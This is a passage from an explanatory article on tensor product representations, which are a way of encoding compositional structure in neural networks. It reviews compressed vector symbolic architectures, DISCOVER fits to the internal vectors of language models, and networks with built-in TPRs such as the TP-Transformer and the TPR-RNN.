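$$\text{un}\otimes L+(\text{lock}\otimes L+\text{able}\otimes R)\otimes R$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives "lock" the role L ⊗ R, meaning the left part of the right part. In the other reading, [[un lock] able], its role is R ⊗ L, the right part of the left part. The two meanings of "unlockable" therefore have different vectors, even though both contain the same three fillers.

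Every level of nesting multiplies by another role vector, so the encoding grows quickly. If fillers have $d$ numbers and roles have $k$, an element at depth $n$ needs

$$d\times k^n$$

numbers. In the example, "un" is at depth 1 and needs 4, while "lock" and "able" are at depth 2 and share a block of 8. With fillers and roles of 20 numbers each, depth 3 needs 160,000 and depth 5 needs 64 million. Roles with only two numbers are much cheaper, but even then a filler of 100 numbers needs 102,400 at depth 10.

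For two-number roles, this is the space needed to store a separate vector at each of the $2^n$ positions that a binary tree can have at depth $n$. A real sentence fills only a few of these positions, so most of the space is unused. Gayler (2003), in *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience*, called TPRs "thoroughly impractical" for this reason. *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2024) makes the same objection.

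### Compressed versions

Gayler's alternative was a family of methods called vector symbolic architectures, which derive from TPRs but keep the encoding at a fixed size. The tensor product of two vectors with $n$ numbers each has $n \times n$ numbers, and these methods usually reduce it to $n$, as *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) explains.

A method called Multiply-Add-Permute keeps only the diagonal of the grid. In the first grid for [lock able], the diagonal is (1, −1), so the 2 from "lock" and the 3 from "able" are lost. Holographic Reduced Representations instead use circular convolution, which adds up the numbers along each diagonal, wrapping round at the edge. This turns the same grid into (1 − 1, 3 + 2), or (0, 5). Two numbers can't preserve all the information in four, so a network can no longer recover every possible pair of fillers exactly.

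With longer vectors, the losses behave more like noise. *Vector symbolic architectures for context-free grammars* (2020) explains that holographic and similar encodings therefore need a clean-up step, in which another network replaces the noisy result with a vector it has stored. Some loss is unavoidable because, as Qiu (2023) proved in *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing*, the TPR is the most compressed method of binding vectors and adding them up that still allows unbinding without error.

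All these variants fit one formula. McCoy and colleagues use what they call a linearly transformed TPR:

$$W\left(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\right)+b$$

The matrix $W$ turns the grid into a vector whose entries are weighted sums of the numbers in the grid, and $b$ is a fixed vector added to it. One choice of $W$ picks out the diagonal, and another adds up the wrapped diagonals. With suitable fillers, roles and $W$, all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of this formula.

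The formula also lets researchers compare TPRs with the vectors inside trained networks, which can be any size. In one set of experiments, McCoy and colleagues used fillers and roles of 20 numbers each, which produce a grid of 400, and $W$ reduced these to the 64 numbers of the network's own vector. $W$ also allows for differences that don't affect the structure, such as reordered units or a rotated space. They compare such differences to measuring height in feet instead of metres.

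Because of this generality, a good fit can't show which member of the family a network uses. McCoy and colleagues accept this limit, since their claim is only about the operations all members share, multiplying fillers with roles and adding the results.

### What a network can compute on TPRs

Storing a structure is useful only if a network can also process it. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, Smolensky (2012) started with a few basic operations on trees: taking the left part, taking the right part, joining two trees into one, and replacing symbols according to a fixed list. He proved that a network can perform any combination of these operations in a single step, by multiplying the TPR by one matrix.

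His example turns a passive sentence into a statement of who does what to whom. The input is

 [[are admired] [by [George Bush]]]]

and the output is admire(George Bush, few world leaders). The function has to find the verb, which is the right part of the left part of the right part, then find "George Bush" and "few world leaders" in the same manner, and join the three in a new order. A symbolic program would carry out these steps one after another. The matrix combines them all, and it works for any phrases in those positions, however long. It can do this for trees of unlimited depth because it consists of a finite block of weights that repeats without end.

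However, a single matrix treats each filler-role pair separately, so how it treats one can't depend on another. Smolensky and colleagues cite the 2012 results for functions such as combining "if q then r" and "if r then s" into "if q then s". A matrix can move q and s to their new places, but it can't check that the two middle statements are the same. It would also produce "if q then s" from "if q then r" and "if t then s", which is a fallacy. A network needs some nonlinear processing as well to make the check.

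The 2012 results on grammar are weaker. Smolensky proved that Harmony, the score used earlier for French liaison, can specify any formal language that a set of rewriting rules generates. In a simplified version, each symbol in a tree lowers the tree's score by 3. It raises the score by 1 if the rules allow the symbol above it, and by 1 for each of the two symbols below it that they allow. With special treatment for the top and bottom of the tree, a grammatical tree scores 0 and every other tree scores less.

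Specifying the best trees is easier than finding them. A network can raise its Harmony step by step, but it may get stuck at a state that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Adding randomness and slowly reducing it solves this problem in principle. But the state with the highest Harmony may be a blend of several trees that doesn't encode any one of them. Smolensky therefore added a process that pulls the network towards vectors that encode discrete trees. The combination worked in simple simulations, but he had no proof that it always finds the right tree.

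Even where there is a proof, it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that a network would learn them. A designer who knows the fillers and roles can write the weights down. Ordinary networks can also approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but the recurrent networks in the SCAN experiments still failed to generalise from "run twice" to "jump twice".

TPRs make part of the learning easier. If a designer supplies the inputs and outputs as TPRs, finding a matrix that turns one into the other is ordinary linear regression. It is harder to learn the filler and role vectors, and which role each word should get, from raw examples. In 1990, Smolensky thought the learning methods of the time were too weak to learn such encodings for language. He argued that even with better methods, researchers would still need the mathematics of TPRs to explain what the networks had learned.

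## Are today's language models only partly compositional?

Smolensky and colleagues called the leading networks of 2022 first-generation because they thought these networks had real but limited compositional structure. The limit differed between the two main designs.

Each layer of a convolutional network is a two-dimensional grid that matches the layout of the image, and the network applies the same feature detectors to every patch. The parts it combines are therefore related only by their position in the image. A plan made of nested sub-plans has no such spatial layout, so Smolensky and colleagues concluded that these networks can't represent it.

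Transformers don't have this restriction, because attention can link any two tokens. These links form a graph, which can in principle describe any structure, including a web of concepts and facts. But Smolensky and colleagues argued that the graph doesn't last, because each layer discards its attention weights after using them to move information between positions. Later layers could use the graph only if an activation vector encoded it, and in their view an ordinary Transformer has no such vector. Their solution was a Transformer that labels each link with a role vector and writes the result into its activations as a TPR.

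### Does the attention graph vanish?

A layer doesn't pass on its attention weights, but the argument also depends on the layer leaving no other trace of which token was related to which. This is doubtful because the residual stream keeps what attention adds to it, and that can depend on the relation.

A Transformer layer runs several copies of attention side by side, called heads, each with its own matrices. Suppose that at the full stop in "Cats chase dogs." one head has learned to look for the subject and another for the object. The first fetches the vector for "cats" and multiplies it by a matrix $M_1$. The second fetches the vector for "dogs" and multiplies it by $M_2$. Together they add

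$$M_1\,\text{cats}+M_2\,\text{dogs}$$

to the stream. For "Dogs chase cats." they would add $M_1\,\text{dogs}+M_2\,\text{cats}$, which is generally a different vector. The attention weights have gone, but the stream still records which animal was the subject. The sum is in fact a linearly transformed TPR, with one role for each head and a matrix $W$ that consists of $M_1$ and $M_2$ side by side.

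This only shows that a Transformer could carry relations forward. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed the same possibility on a much larger scale by programming a Transformer by hand. The prompt contains one worked example, such as "the program was translated by a compiler" turned into "translated (a compiler, the program)". The network has to convert a new sentence in the same way, turning "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". It can also do this with strings of random symbols, where knowing English doesn't help.

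They wrote the procedure as a series of rules. Each rule checks whether certain variables have certain values and, if so, writes new values into variables that later rules can read. A compiler then turned the rules into the weights of a slightly modified Transformer, whose attention is all-or-none instead of graded. Three of the network's designers, including Smolensky, also wrote the 2022 article with the argument about the vanishing graph. The designers don't claim that training would find the same weights.

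A trained network also provides some evidence. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer Transformer that other researchers trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. It receives only lists of moves, with no description of the board, and learns to predict which moves are legal next. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for a representation of the board in its vectors. They treated the 64 squares as roles and the three possible states of a square (empty, own piece, opponent's piece) as fillers. Their method recovered the state of the squares from the layer 7 activations with 99% accuracy.

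Earlier researchers had reached the same accuracy with 192 unrelated directions, one for each pairing of a square with a state, so that accuracy alone doesn't show that the network stores squares and colours as separate parts. But the TPR version needs only 56,582 learned numbers instead of 98,304, because all the squares share the same three filler vectors. Its learned square vectors also reflect the board's rows and columns. When Lee and colleagues changed a square's colour in the activations, the network's predictions changed to fit the new board. A plain Transformer can therefore keep track of what is where and use this in later computation, at least in a small world with a fixed grid.

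### Fitting a TPR to a network that reverses lists

Language is much less tidy than a board game. McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER ("Dissecting Compositionality in Vector Representations") to test whether networks learn TPRs for symbolic tasks more generally. McCoy and others introduced it in 2019 for recurrent networks, and the 2026 work extends it to large language models.

McCoy and colleagues' running example is a small recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its encoder compresses the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder produces the reversed list from that vector alone. They trained ten copies of the network, and all ten correctly reversed every list in a test set of new lists. The vector must therefore contain both the letters and their order, although the 64 numbers look meaningless to a human reader.

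DISCOVER then works in four steps:

1. The researcher picks a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the positions the network distinguishes.
2. A learning algorithm finds a vector for each letter, a vector for each role, and the $W$ and $b$ of a linearly transformed TPR. It adjusts all of these until the formula's vector for each list is as close as possible to the encoder's.
3. The researcher disconnects the encoder and gives the decoder the formula's vectors for lists that played no part in the fitting.
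4. The researcher counts how often the decoder still produces the entire correct output.

The algorithm in step 2 fits the formula to the encoder's vectors without using the decoder's output, so the decoder provides an independent check on whether the formula has captured the important information in those vectors.

McCoy and colleagues tried five role schemes, which treat the list Q M Z C as follows:

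| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 6 |
| From the right | 4th from last | 3rd from last | 2nd from last | last | 6 |
| Both directions | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after | 21 |
| Neighbours | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end | 729 |
| No order | present | present | present | present | 1 |

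With roles that count from both directions, the decoder got at least 99.98% of the lists right in all ten copies. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well. The decoder did badly when roles counted only from the left or ignored order. This makes sense for reversal, because the last letter of the input has to come out first.

The failures matter as much as the successes, because they show that a TPR can't fit just anything. If a network uses roles counted from the left, for example, its vectors must satisfy

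$$\text{QMZ}-\text{QS}+\text{VS}=\text{VMZ}$$

where each group of letters stands for the vector of that list. Subtracting QS removes the Q in first place, and adding VS puts a V there, while the two copies of S cancel. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists would break this rule. Nor does a scheme succeed simply by having more numbers to adjust, since the neighbour scheme has 729 roles and did worse than the scheme with 21.

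McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network, including Transformers, and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. With roles from both directions, the average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations and above 99% in the others. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where input order doesn't matter. The scheme without order now fitted these networks quite well. So DISCOVER doesn't find order in every network, and networks seem to rely on order mainly when their task requires it.

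### What a full stop contains

A large language model has a vector for every token at every layer instead of one for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore started with the vector at the full stop, the first token at which the model has processed the whole sentence. They studied seven models with public weights: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. Each model had to fit on one graphics processor, so the test excluded the largest commercial systems.

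They first checked whether the full stop's vector holds the sentence. They trained a separate, smaller Transformer, here called the unpacker, to rebuild the sentence from that vector. It always rebuilt sentences like "The spy helped the poet" correctly. For lists of three to five nouns, it usually got more than 85% exactly right. For more complex sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", it usually got more than half right, with a single wrong word counted as a failure.

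They then fitted TPRs to these vectors and gave the fitted versions to the unpacker. With subject, verb and object as the roles, the unpacker rebuilt the simple sentences perfectly for all seven models. On lists, roles based on position counted from both ends worked about as well as the model's own vectors.

The complex sentences made it possible to compare two schemes that are indistinguishable when every sentence follows the same pattern. One scheme labelled each word by its position in the sentence, and the other by its grammatical role, such as "adjective modifying the subject". Position fitted much better. McCoy and colleagues suspected that this was because the unpacker had to write the words out in order, so they trained new unpackers to output a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead, but position still fitted better.

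A code for word order is a fairly limited form of compositional structure. It distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's main concern, but it doesn't group words into phrases, so it couldn't separate the two meanings of "unlockable". If the vectors for full stops were typical of all the vectors in a language model, Smolensky and colleagues would have a good case for calling the model's structure limited.

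### GPT-OSS on six symbolic tasks

The full-stop experiment also has a gap, because the unpacker reads the fitted vectors and the language model doesn't. To find out whether a language model uses TPR structure itself, McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while it worked on six tasks:

- arithmetic with two operations, such as 7 + -6 * 3
- picking the first valid conclusion from two premises, such as "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters"
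- predicting the output of a few lines of Python code
- turning an active sentence into a passive one
- changing a sentence from the past tense to the present
- turning a statement into a yes/no question.

They fitted a TPR formula for each of the model's 25 layers. Then, in every layer, they replaced the vectors of all the input tokens except those in the text shared by every prompt, and let the model write its answer. The experiment took a little over 3,000 hours of computing on high-end processors.

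The role schemes differed in whether a token's vector holds only that token or every earlier token as well, and in whether a token's role is its position in the sequence or something specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list called x". The scheme that combined earlier tokens with task-specific roles was best on all six tasks. With it, GPT-OSS came within 2.36 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Its normal accuracy was 76% on the logic task, 94% on passives and above 96% on the rest, so the fitted vectors reproduce a model that mostly gets these tasks right.

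On the three grammar tasks, the task-specific roles are grammatical positions, and they did only slightly better than roles based on position in the sequence. In five of the six tasks, the better scheme also had more roles (3,771 against 1,329 for the code task), but in the logic task it had fewer. When McCoy and colleagues edited the vectors to distinguish the effects of grammar from those of word order, the results favoured grammar. GPT-OSS thus seems to store more grammatical information in the vectors of other tokens than in the full stop's vector, which fits earlier findings of grammatical information in language models.

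The result also bears on the vanishing graph. The original Transformer added a vector for each position to its input, so later layers could have read the positions from there. GPT-OSS instead uses position only when it matches queries with keys, and each layer discards the result of that matching after using it. Yet its residual stream contains roles that depend on position, and editing these roles changes its answers. Attention must have put this information there. Nothing in a Transformer's design forces it to encode relations in its vectors, as the 2022 argument held, but training can lead it to do so anyway.

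How much structure it encodes is harder to establish. The researcher has to supply the role scheme, and a scheme can fit well even if it contains more distinctions than the network uses. For instance, roles that give positions from both the left and the right will always fit a network that encodes position only from the left, because the extra information need not affect the formula's output. McCoy and colleagues also assumed the same roles in all 25 layers, though different layers probably encode different things. They accept these limits because they wanted to know whether some TPR fits, not which is simplest. In 2020, Soulos and others built a version of DISCOVER that finds roles automatically, but nobody has yet made it work on everything a large model can do.

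### Parts, or a long list of pairs?

A good fit doesn't yet answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection, because a TPR formula can also fit the kind of network they criticised, in which "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one loved" are unrelated features. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the matrix $W$ can store a separate, arbitrary vector for each filler-role pair, which makes the formula a lookup table.

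McCoy and colleagues showed that this danger is real by building two networks whose structure they knew. One encoded lists with a genuine TPR, and the other gave every pair of letter and position its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted both very well. The difference appeared only when they left certain pairs out of the fitting, such as C in third place. For the genuine TPR, they could calculate the missing pair's vector from C in other places and other letters in third place. For the random vectors, this failed completely because the missing pair's vector was unrelated to the others.

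They then used the same test on the trained networks, with a demanding baseline. Suppose the formula has to encode A M C D Q W, and it has never met A, C or D in those places. It can place M, Q and W correctly. Even without any systematic link between letters and places, a lucky guess could put the other three letters in the three empty places, and there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways of doing so. With $n$ withheld pairs, the best possible accuracy without systematic binding is therefore

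$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

This is 100% for one pair, 50% for two, 17% for three and 4% for four, so the test is informative only when several pairs are missing.

For all seven language models, the fits to the middle layer were well above this baseline, though in some models the fits to the first layer were at or below it. The letter networks also passed, except the standard Transformer on the alternating task. GPT-OSS passed on five of its six tasks but not on arithmetic. In the trials that McCoy and colleagues used to tune the method, the arithmetic fit scored 43% with two withheld pairs, below the 50% that guessing could reach. The fits for the other five tasks scored between 94% and 100%.

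The arithmetic result is a warning, because the ordinary fit had come within 2.36 points of the model's own accuracy on this task. GPT-OSS may store numbers here as unrelated pairs. But the fit was also based on little data, since withholding left only six of the nine non-zero digits in each place.

The successes also depend on how the formula is fitted. Without a penalty that pushes the formula to use fewer dimensions, the fits for three of the language models scored 0% when five pairs were missing. With the penalty, they scored between 86% and 90%. The result still holds because no penalty could produce the right vector for a missing pair if the model's vectors had no pattern to extend. But since the fitting method can cause a failure, a failure such as the one in arithmetic is weaker evidence than a success.

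### Nearly symbolic

In the full-stop experiment, the unpacker rebuilt 71% of the complex sentences from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer vectors, but 96% from the TPRs fitted to them. This is surprising because the unpacker had trained only on the model's own vectors, which the TPRs were supposed to approximate.

McCoy and colleagues explain this by supposing that the model's vectors contain a noisy TPR. The unpacker would have learned to rely on the TPR and made mistakes because of the noise. The fitted formula then gave it the same structure without the noise, so it would have made fewer mistakes.

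They take this as support for limitivism, their name for a view Smolensky put forward in 1988. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice realise them only approximately. It falls between the view that successful networks make symbols unnecessary and the view that they succeed by implementing a symbol system exactly. McCoy and colleagues leave open which limit is relevant. It could be unlimited training, size or numerical precision, for example.

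The 71% and 96% scores are not entirely comparable, however. The formula builds its vector from a complete list of the words and their places, so every word is included. GPT-OSS has to build its vector from its own processing of the sentence, and its vector at the full stop may leave out some of the words. The 25-point gap could therefore come from missing information as well as noise. The result still shows that the unpacker reads vectors in a TPR-like format, because it could not otherwise do so well on vectors it had never trained on. It doesn't show that the model's own vector contains a perfect copy of the sentence.

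Measuring the fit directly also suggests that the structure is approximate. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) reports how much of the variation in a network's vectors a fitted TPR accounts for. In small recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of numbers, it accounts for 94% on average. In three models designed to turn a text into a single vector, it accounts for more than 90%. For the vectors at full stops in three large language models, including GPT-OSS, the only guarantee is that it accounts for at least 60%. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this figure is lower because these models were not trained to represent a sentence at its full stop.

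Their sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef" and differed only in the subject, verb and object, so the variation that the TPR misses can't come from other words. Some of it may come from imperfect fitting. The rest must come from interactions between the three words, such as a vector for "chef" as object that changes with who is seeing the chef. A sum of separate filler-role pairs can't represent such interactions. They would depart from the idea that the whole is the sum of its parts, though not necessarily in a harmful way, since people also use neighbouring words to interpret a word.

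The departures might even be the kind of structure the Continuity Principle requires. DISCOVER has so far used only fillers and roles that are fully present or absent, so it can't detect graded structure like the half-present t of "petit ami" and would treat it as error. The tasks are also unlikely to produce such structure. McCoy and colleagues point out that a simple symbolic program could do all of them perfectly, whereas much of ordinary language is only partly systematic. Their evidence therefore concerns almost entirely the Compositionality Principle, in the area where symbols have always worked best.

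Even there, it covers only how networks encode structures, not how they process them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. Researchers don't yet know how ordinary Transformers build TPR-like vectors or how later layers use them. The hand-programmed Transformer provides hypotheses, but they still need testing in trained models.

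### Compositional vectors without compositional generalisation

Networks often fail on new combinations of words and roles, which is odd if they store the two as separate parts. The mistakes with "hedgehog" as an object, for instance, come from networks that Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained in 2020 to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. A network with TPRs should have vectors for "hedgehog" and for the object role, and would only need to combine them.

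McCoy and colleagues illustrate their explanation, that networks may form compositional vectors only for combinations they have met, with word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns a vector for each word. Its vectors are famous for roughly obeying

$$\text{king}-\text{man}+\text{woman}=\text{queen}$$

which looks like compositional structure (later researchers have questioned how well it holds). But word2vec is just a table with one row of numbers for each word. The pattern exists only because training adjusted every row separately, including the row for "queen". If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, nothing would have moved its row to the right place. The finished table can be compositional even though the program has no means of extending the pattern to a new entry.

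The thought experiment shows why the tests with withheld pairs don't settle the matter, although language models are far more complex than a table. McCoy and colleagues withheld "scientist" as a subject from the formula but not from the language model, which had presumably been trained on many sentences about what scientists do. The formula could predict the model's vector for "scientist" as subject because training had already put that vector in a systematic place. The tests don't show whether the vector would be there if the combination had never appeared in the model's training data. To find out, researchers would have to withhold combinations from the model's own training and then look at the vectors it produces for them.

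Language models may not be so dependent on their training data. Smolensky and colleagues note that Transformers do rather well on new symbol patterns when the prompt includes an example, and no training text could have contained every sentence the models can rearrange in this way. But in 2024 the researchers still thought that even the best networks lacked humans' very robust compositional generalisation.

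"Partly compositional" therefore no longer means what it did in 2022. In the cases tested so far, ordinary Transformers usually pass structure from layer to layer, though imprecisely and perhaps only for the kinds of combination found in their training data. Since a network's vectors can have structure without TPRs, the case for building TPRs in has to be that they would make this structure more exact or extend it to combinations absent from training.

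## How do networks with built-in compositional structure work, and what did they achieve?

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers built several networks designed to construct or read TPRs. Smolensky and colleagues call these networks the second generation and treat them as the main evidence that more compositional structure makes a network better. Their 2022 article uses nicknames such as StoryNet and ProgNet for models first published under other names. The models are small by today's standards, so they are useful mainly for comparing networks with built-in TPRs to similar networks without them.

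### Attention with role vectors

The most general design is the TP-Transformer (nicknamed NECSTransformer). *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) applied it to maths problems written as text.

In an ordinary Transformer, each attention head fetches a weighted average of values and transforms it with its own matrix, and the layer adds the results. The only label on a piece of fetched information is therefore the head that fetched it, so a layer with eight heads has eight labels for all the relations between tokens.

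The TP-Transformer replaces these fixed labels with vectors. Besides a query, a key and a value, each head computes a role vector from the vector at the receiving position, using a fourth learned matrix. The head treats what it has fetched as the filler and multiplies it by the role vector, number by number. Leaving out constants, the layer's attention output is

$$\sum_h W_h\,(v_h\odot r_h)$$

where $v_h$ is the average that head $h$ has fetched, $r_h$ is its role vector, $W_h$ is its matrix, and ⊙ stands for number-by-number multiplication. Removing $r_h$ gives the formula for an ordinary Transformer. If a head fetches (3, −1) and the role vector is (1, 0.5), the product is (3, −0.5). With the role vector (−1, 2), the same content becomes (−3, −2). The role can vary smoothly with the position and the input, so the network isn't limited to eight kinds of relation.

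This multiplication keeps only the diagonal of the full tensor product. Each head works with 64 numbers, so the full product would be a grid of 4,096. Schlag and colleagues found the full product too computationally demanding for their dataset unless they made the vectors too small for the task. They argue that the diagonal is a good substitute because training can adjust the value and role matrices so that it holds the most important part of the grid. Their argument shows that suitable matrices exist, but training may not find them.

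The layer adds the bound vectors to the residual stream, and the usual feed-forward network processes the result. The next layer therefore receives a vector that contains both the relation and the content, which the designers intended as a remedy for the vanishing attention graph. No component unbinds this vector, so later layers have to learn how to use the bound vectors.

Schlag and colleagues also explain why an ordinary Transformer might need the labels. Suppose a network has to distinguish (a/b)/(c/d) from (a/d)/(c/b), and that each layer consists of a single attention head. In the first layer, the position of a fetches b and the position of c fetches d. In the second layer, another position fetches both results in equal amounts. Apart from a scaling factor and a further matrix, it receives

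$$a+c+M(b+d)$$

where $M$ is what the first layer does to fetched vectors. It would receive exactly the same sum if a had fetched d and c had fetched b, so the two expressions are indistinguishable. With role vectors, the sum becomes

$$a+c+M(b\odot r_a+d\odot r_c)$$

and exchanging b and d changes it, provided that the roles $r_a$ and $r_c$ differ.

The argument is correct for this simplified network, but a real Transformer has several heads and a feed-forward network after each attention layer. The feed-forward network can combine a with b before the second layer fetches anything. Schlag and colleagues accept that these components might remove the ambiguity, though they doubt the separation would be clean. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect an advantage, but experiments are needed to measure how large that advantage is.

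### A small gain in mathematics

The Mathematics Dataset contains computer-generated problems in 56 categories, from arithmetic to calculus and probability. A network reads each problem as a string of characters, such as "Calculate 66.6*12.14", and gets credit only if every character of its answer is correct (here 808.524). Schlag and colleagues trained their networks on 120 million problems. They then tested them on new problems from the same range and on problems outside that range:

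| Network | Weights | Training problems | New problems, same range | New problems, outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 44.2 million | 86.60% | 79.54% | 53.28% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 89.01% | 81.92% | 54.67% |
| TP-Transformer B | 43.0 million | 87.53% | 80.52% | 52.04% |
| TP-Transformer C | 30.0 million | 86.33% | 79.02% | 54.71% |

The TP-Transformer scored almost 6 points higher than the previous best published result on problems from the same range, which was 76%. Of those points, 3.5 came from a better plain Transformer, which was larger than the earlier plain Transformer and trained for twice as many steps. The other 2.4 points are the TP-Transformer's improvement over this new baseline.

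The TP-Transformer also has 11% more weights than this baseline, because it needs extra matrices to compute the roles. Version B is a fairer comparison, since its slightly narrower layers make it a little smaller than the plain Transformer. It scored 1 point higher than the plain Transformer on problems from the training range and 1.2 points lower outside it. Version C, which has about a third fewer weights than the plain Transformer, scored half a point lower within the training range and 1.4 points higher outside it. Role vectors thus seem to improve performance somewhat for a given number of weights, but they don't reliably help with problems beyond the training range.

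Role vectors seem mainly to have helped the TP-Transformer fit the training problems, on which it scores higher than the other networks. All four networks score about 7 points lower on new problems from the same range than on the training problems. If role vectors had improved generalisation, the TP-Transformer's drop should have been smaller than the others'.

The help may not come from roles and fillers. Multiplying a vector by another vector that depends on the input is also what a gate does, and gates are common components that let some numbers through and suppress others. Schlag and colleagues point out this similarity and note that gates have improved several other kinds of network. But they also found that some of the learned role vectors distinguish numbers in numerators from numbers in denominators, and it isn't obvious why a gate with no structural function would do that.

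Unequal training can make the advantage look much larger. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports about 83% for a TP-Transformer and 61% for a plain Transformer on mixed arithmetic. But the TP-Transformer had trained for 1.7 million steps and the plain one for 700,000, so the 22-point difference can't be attributed to the design.

### Copying five digits

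Smolensky and colleagues isolated compositional generalisation in a much simpler experiment. They withheld particular combinations from the training data, which nobody had done for the maths problems. A network had to encode five digits, such as 3 9 7 4 7, and reproduce them in order. The training data left out every sequence in which any digit matched its position, such as a 1 in first place or a 2 in second place. The example sequence was left out because its fourth digit is a 4. To copy it, a network must combine what it has learned about the digit 4 with what it has learned about the fourth position.

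If the digits run from 0 to 9, this rule excludes 40,951 of the 100,000 possible sequences. The training data can still contain each digit in every position but one, so a network has plenty of evidence that digits and positions combine freely.

The experiment compared an LSTM (a recurrent network with a memory that it can protect from being overwritten), a plain Transformer, and a TP-Transformer. Smolensky and colleagues trained 100 copies of each and counted how many learned to do the task without a mistake on any possible sequence. None of the LSTMs did, compared with about a third of the Transformers and over two thirds of the TP-Transformers.

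The networks also made different errors. The LSTM became less accurate as more of a sequence's digits appeared in withheld positions. It tended to swap neighbouring digits so that the digit in a withheld position moved to a familiar one, for example turning 3 9 7 4 7 into 3 9 4 7 7. The accuracy of both kinds of Transformer hardly fell on such sequences. On sequences without withheld combinations, all three networks eventually reached 100% accuracy, but the TP-Transformer needed only about a tenth as many training examples.

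This is the clearest evidence in the 2022 article that more built-in structure helps a network generalise. However, the difference between the two Transformers may be smaller than it looks. A network that makes one mistake in 100,000 sequences counts as a failure, so the gap between one third and two thirds is compatible with a tiny gap in average accuracy. The largest difference in behaviour was between the LSTM and the plain Transformer, which has no built-in TPR.

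Copying also suits Transformers. To produce the fourth digit, a Transformer only has to attend to the fourth position and copy whichever digit is there. How well this works depends on how the network encodes position. Other researchers had already found that such design choices have a large effect on compositional generalisation in plain Transformers, so one plain Transformer is a limited baseline.

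### A memory for stories

In *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018) built a more specialised network, the TPR-RNN (StoryNet), which answers questions about short stories. The stories come from bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks. In a typical task, the network reads sentences such as "Mary went to the kitchen" and then has to answer "Where is Mary?" with one word.

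The network stores facts in a cube of numbers. Each fact is a tensor product of three vectors, for an entity, a relation and a second entity, such as

$$\text{Mary}\otimes\text{is at}\otimes\text{kitchen}$$

and the memory is the sum of all current facts. The English labels are only for illustration, since the network learns its own vectors. For each new sentence, five small networks produce two entity vectors and three relation vectors, and the memory changes in three ways. Suppose the next sentence is "Mary went to the garden":

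1. **Write.** The network unbinds the memory with "Mary" and "is at", which returns "kitchen". It subtracts the old fact and adds the new one, so that the memory changes by Mary ⊗ is at ⊗ (garden − kitchen).
2. **Move.** It stores the old value again under a second relation, for instance as Mary ⊗ was at ⊗ kitchen.
3. **Backlink.** It stores the new fact in the opposite direction, for instance as garden ⊗ contains ⊗ Mary.

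Before the second and third changes, the network also removes any fact that already occupies the place.

To answer a question, the network can follow a chain of up to three facts. When asked where the football is, for example, the network can first retrieve the person holding it and then use that person's vector to retrieve a location. Training sets all the weights by the usual method, using only the correct answers. The designers supplied the operations, and the network learned which vectors to use in them.

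A single network trained on all 20 tasks together had an average error of 1.34%. This compares with 12.8% for the Differentiable Neural Computer, an earlier network that learns to read and write a separate memory, and 6.4% for a later version of that system. Schlag and Schmidhuber also removed some of the operations and trained a network on each task separately. With only "write", the error was below 5% on 12 tasks. Adding "move" raised this to 16 tasks, while adding "backlink" instead raised it to 19.

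They then tested new combinations of names and tasks by adding five new names to eight tasks that use the same four names. During training, Alex appeared in all eight tasks, Glenn in six, Jordan in four, Mike in two and Logan in only one. The test used every name in every task. A network that had learned about locations and possessions separately from particular people should do as well with Logan as with Alex.

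The TPR-RNN remained accurate on pairs of names and tasks that were absent from its training data. According to Smolensky and colleagues, its lead over the previous best system was larger for names that appeared in fewer training tasks. This pattern, which overall accuracy alone could not show, is what we would expect if the built-in separation of entities and relations caused the advantage.

The comparison wasn't equal, though, and Schlag and Schmidhuber call it "a bit inconclusive". Their network received each sentence as a unit, whereas the Differentiable Neural Computer read one word at a time and had to work out which words belonged together. A word-by-word version of the TPR-RNN solved many of the tasks in early trials, but they thought it might need substantial changes to solve all of them. The memory also suits the stories unusually well, because most of their sentences state a relation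 between two things. The test shows that a network can use this structure to generalise when its designer knows the structure in advance.

### Writing programs one command at a time

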